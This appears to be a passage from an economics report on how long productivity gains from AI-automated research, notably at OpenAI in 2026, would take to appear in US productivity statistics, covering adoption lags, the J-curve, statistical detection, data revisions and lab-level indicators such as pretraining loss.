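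## How long would an effect take to appear in the statistics?

Research at OpenAI changed quickly in 2026, but such a change can show up in national productivity figures only after someone turns the research results into something usable, firms adopt it, and statisticians measure the effect.

### From the laboratory to the published figure

The shortest delay from research to productivity described earlier is the two years assumed for applied research in the official spillover series. The longest is for public research, whose effect was clearest after 8 to 15 years.

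Automation would shorten only some steps of research. Suppose a new battery takes four years to develop, with one year spent designing it and analysing results, and three spent building cells and charging them until they wear out. If machines did the design and analysis ten times faster, development would still take 3.1 years. Good simulations might save more time by replacing some of the tests.

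The next stage is adoption. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr argued in a speech (Federal Reserve, 2026) that firms will probably have to reorganise, retrain workers and pay for experiments before they get the full benefit of AI. He cited a McKinsey finding that most businesses using AI were still experimenting or running pilots.

AI use has spread quickly but is often light. An Economist article, reprinted in The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, cites an estimate that 41 percent of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31 percent a year earlier. But *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reports that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

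Firms don't necessarily need AI to use the products of automated research. A hospital that has no AI, for example, can still prescribe a drug that AI designed. Such inventions might therefore spread about as fast as earlier inventions did.

Publication is the shortest delay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published TFP for 2025 in March 2026, and its quarterly labour productivity figures usually appear about five weeks after the quarter ends. Figures for the third quarter of 2025 came out two months late because of a 43-day government shutdown, according to The Productivity Institute.

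Delays in adopting new ideas also spread an effect out over time. Suppose automation immediately doubled the contribution of research, adding 0.4 percentage points to annual growth, but each year's extra ideas came into use evenly over the next ten years. After five years, growth would be 0.2 percentage points higher than before. TFP would be 0.5 percent above its old trend, compared with 2 percent if firms had used every idea immediately.

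### The productivity J-curve

Even after firms start adopting a technology, measured productivity may fall before it rises. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Syverson explains it in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank.

TFP looks too low at first and too high later because the national accounts miss the know-how that firms build.

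In the example below, a company's true TFP grows by 1 percent a year, and its workforce and equipment stay the same. For three years it takes some staff off their usual work to build know-how. From the following year, that know-how raises the company's productive capacity by the equivalent of a fifth of the labour used to build it.

| Year | Staff building know-how (percent) | Recorded output | Measured TFP growth (percent) | True TFP growth (percent) |
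|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 2 | 99.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 98.3 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 102.2 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 105.7 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 106.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

An economist would think the technology had failed if they looked only at years 1 and 2, and that it had more than tripled productivity growth if they looked only at years 3 and 4.

Syverson and his colleagues found that, for earlier technologies, statistics could understate productivity for well over a decade, and the accumulated error could exceed 10 percent of productivity. Syverson concludes that slow measured growth doesn't show that AI has had no effect.

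The J-curve is too easy an explanation for disappointing figures, because growth would also be slow if AI were having little effect. To tell the two explanations apart, economists need separate evidence that firms are investing heavily in training and reorganisation.

### How many years of data are needed?

TFP growth varies so much from year to year that a real improvement can be hard to see. Annual growth in private nonfarm business, calculated from the BLS index, averaged 0.86 percent between 1988 and 2025, with a standard deviation of 1.07 percentage points. Leaving out 2020 to 2022, when the pandemic caused large swings, reduces the standard deviation to 0.91 points.

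If these variations are random, the average over n years has a standard error of 1.07 ÷ √n. A reasonable test is to say that growth has risen once the new average is two standard errors above the old one, which would happen by chance only about 2 percent of the time. The number of years needed for an even chance of passing this test is then:

Years needed = (2 × 1.07 ÷ rise in growth)²

A rise of 0.5 points takes about 18 years to detect, and a rise of 3 points takes one year. The table also shows the time needed for an 80 percent chance of detection, and how long detection takes if the rise builds up evenly over ten years.

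| Lasting rise in TFP growth (points a year) | Immediate rise, even chance (years) | Immediate rise, 80 percent chance (years) | Gradual rise, even chance (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 37 | 27 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| 3.0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

A single year's growth is not reliable evidence. TFP grew by 3.9 percent in 2021, which would have passed the test for a 3-point rise, but fell by 1.1 percent in 2022. Two years of data would be much more convincing, because no two consecutive years since 1987 have averaged more than 2.3 percent, and a 3-point rise would bring the average to about 3.9 percent.

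The estimated waits in the table are too short for small rises because they are based on an old average of exactly 0.86 percent, which is itself an estimate from noisy data. Allowing for the error in that average nearly doubles the wait for a 0.5-point rise, from 18 years to 35, but hardly changes the wait for a 3-point rise.

The underlying trend in TFP growth also shifts for reasons other than automated research. TFP grew by 1.5 percent a year between 1995 and 2005 but by only 0.5 percent a year over the following decade. Even a clearly detected rise of half a percentage point could therefore have another cause.

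Level effects are harder to detect because the boost to growth fades. In the earlier example, a 1.7-fold rise in research effort initially raised TFP growth from 1 to 1.7 percent. Over 20 years, the average gain would be about 0.45 percentage points a year, just below the 0.48 needed to pass the test. Waiting longer would not help, because the average gain would shrink about as fast as the standard error. TFP would end up 19 percent above its old trend, but the test would never have a better than even chance of detecting the change.

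### Revisions

The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that TFP grew by 1.3 percent in 2024. In December 2025 it raised the figure for private business to 1.5 percent. Its *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (2025) attributes the change to updated data on output and hours.

| Growth in private business, 2024 (percent) | March 2025 estimate | December 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| TFP | 1.3 | 1.5 |
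| Output | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Combined inputs | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Capital input | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Labour input | 0.7 | 0.6 |

By March 2026, the estimate for private business had risen again, to 1.6 percent, and the estimate for the narrower private nonfarm sector was 1.5 percent. A revision of 0.2 points is half of what research is estimated to add to growth in a typical year.

Capital input changed most. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the first estimate for each year divides capital into only 6 types of asset, compared with 90 in later estimates. This could matter during an AI investment boom, because a broad category such as equipment combines data-centre chips with lathes, which last much longer.

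Quarterly figures can change even more. Quartz (2026) reported that the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of labour productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8 to 0.3 percent. The Bureau first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.6 percent (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026), then raised it to 4.9 percent in December.

These rates are annualised, meaning they show the growth that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a year. Annualising roughly quadruples both the quarter's growth and any error in it. The same revision was much smaller when measured over the whole year to the third quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the original figure, which was revised to 2.4 percent.

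### What the figures show up to late 2026

Labour productivity has recently grown faster than it did in the 2010s. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* puts growth in business output per hour at 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5 percent between 2005 and 2022 and 3.3 percent between 1996 and 2004.

TFP gives weaker evidence of an improvement. In private nonfarm business it grew by 1.6 percent in 2023, 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025. The average, 1.3 percent, is about half a percentage point above the long-run average. With three years of data, the gap would have to be at least 1.2 percentage points to pass the test above.

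The utilisation-adjusted series, which removes the estimated effect of working people and machines harder, looks worse. The San Francisco Fed's quarterly data can be used to break down labour productivity growth over the four quarters to mid-2026:

| Source of growth in output per hour | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|
| Higher utilisation | 1.5 |
| Capital deepening and labour composition | 0.9 |
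| Utilisation-adjusted TFP | −0.4 |
| Total | 2.0 |

All three measures can therefore be right at once. Output per hour rose by 2.0 percent, TFP rose by 1.1 percent, and adjusted TFP, the part that best represents new technology, fell slightly. One year of adjusted TFP data is weak evidence of the trend, because the quarterly changes ranged from a 2.4 percent rise in the third quarter of 2025 to a 2.2 percent fall in the second quarter of 2026, both at annual rates.

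The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that assumes productivity switches between long periods of fast and slow growth. With data to the end of 2025, the model gives a 57 percent probability of a fast period when applied to labour productivity, but only 21 percent when applied to utilisation-adjusted TFP.

The Fed's economists also ran the model with data that stopped in 1997, two or three years into the computer boom. The probabilities were rising then too, and labour productivity gave a more optimistic result than TFP, but neither measure showed that a boom had begun. Economists in 1997 would have been even less certain, because the test used revised figures that they didn't have.

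This is a good reason not to dismiss AI because of weak TFP growth. It gives little reason to expect another boom, though, because any surge of investment can make labour productivity grow faster than TFP, whether or not better technology follows.

### Is AI responsible?

In a paper published in November 2026 but mostly completed in June, Carollo and colleagues judge that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far. They attribute the recent improvement mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually.

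Syverson also thinks the timing makes AI unlikely to be the only initial cause of the faster growth. By his figures, labour productivity growth rose from about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s to about 2.2 percent from mid-2022, when AI investment was still small compared with the economy. Business creation and movement between jobs had both picked up after the pandemic, which fits the timing better. But AI could have started to contribute since then.

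Changes in who works may also have raised labour productivity. The Nightly notes that tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where productivity is relatively low. This raises the average even if nobody becomes more productive. TFP should exclude some of this gain because it adjusts for workers' age, education and sex, though not for their industry.

Syverson looked for an effect of AI more directly by comparing sectors. For each sector, he calculated how much more it contributed to annual productivity growth in 2019–2025 than in 2007–2019. He then compared this change with the share of the sector's firms using AI in a 2025 Census Bureau survey, giving larger firms more weight.

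Sectors that used more AI tended to have a larger increase, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail was the main exception, with a large acceleration and little use of AI. Leaving it out more than doubles the correlation, but Syverson rightly warns against this because removing the case that fits worst usually makes a pattern look stronger.

The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that the sector's productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, quoted by Fortune (2026), concluded from rising output and falling employment in information and communication technology that AI was making a large contribution.

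Comparing businesses by how much they use AI is better suited to measuring ordinary automation than automated research. If a software company uses AI to invent a better stock-control system, most of the gain may go to shops that don't use AI. In the comparison, that gain would then look like evidence against AI.

### Do measures nearer the laboratory give earlier warning?

AI companies can measure changes in their own research within weeks. Their figures could show that research is speeding up years before TFP does, but they don't show how much output will rise.

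OpenAI's task completion rate is the share of research tasks that its agents finish without help. In October 2026, it reached 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

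A higher completion rate may not speed up research much. Suppose tasks of two to four hours take up 20 percent of a researcher's time. When agents' success rate on these tasks rises from 23 to 46 percent, they take over another 23 percent of that work, which frees less than 5 percent of the researcher's time. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than its measures of agent use and coding suggest, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks.

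A company could instead measure results by tracking how capable its models are, but the figures could be hard to interpret. If capabilities kept rising at a steady rate while AI did more and more of the research, AI could still be helping. Ideas might be getting harder to find, in which case the company might need the extra research effort just to maintain its pace.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts new text after the first stage of training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), using figures OpenAI had published for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

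OpenAI's research may not have become seven times faster. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the sudden improvement in 2026 came from work that people had done earlier. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but it is a plausible alternative to the explanation that AI suddenly sped up the research.

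Pretraining loss also misses part of what makes AI useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore make its models much better at research without reducing the loss.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which more capable AI models do more AI research work, which raises total research effort and leads to better models. He estimates that the extra research labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without a shortage of computing power holding it back, but he thinks such a shortage could still matter later.

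Even an accurate measure of that whole loop would cover only AI research. To convert it into TFP, an economist would also need to know three things that a sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls does not show: how much better models speed up work in fields such as medicine and materials, how soon firms use the results, and how much that saves them.
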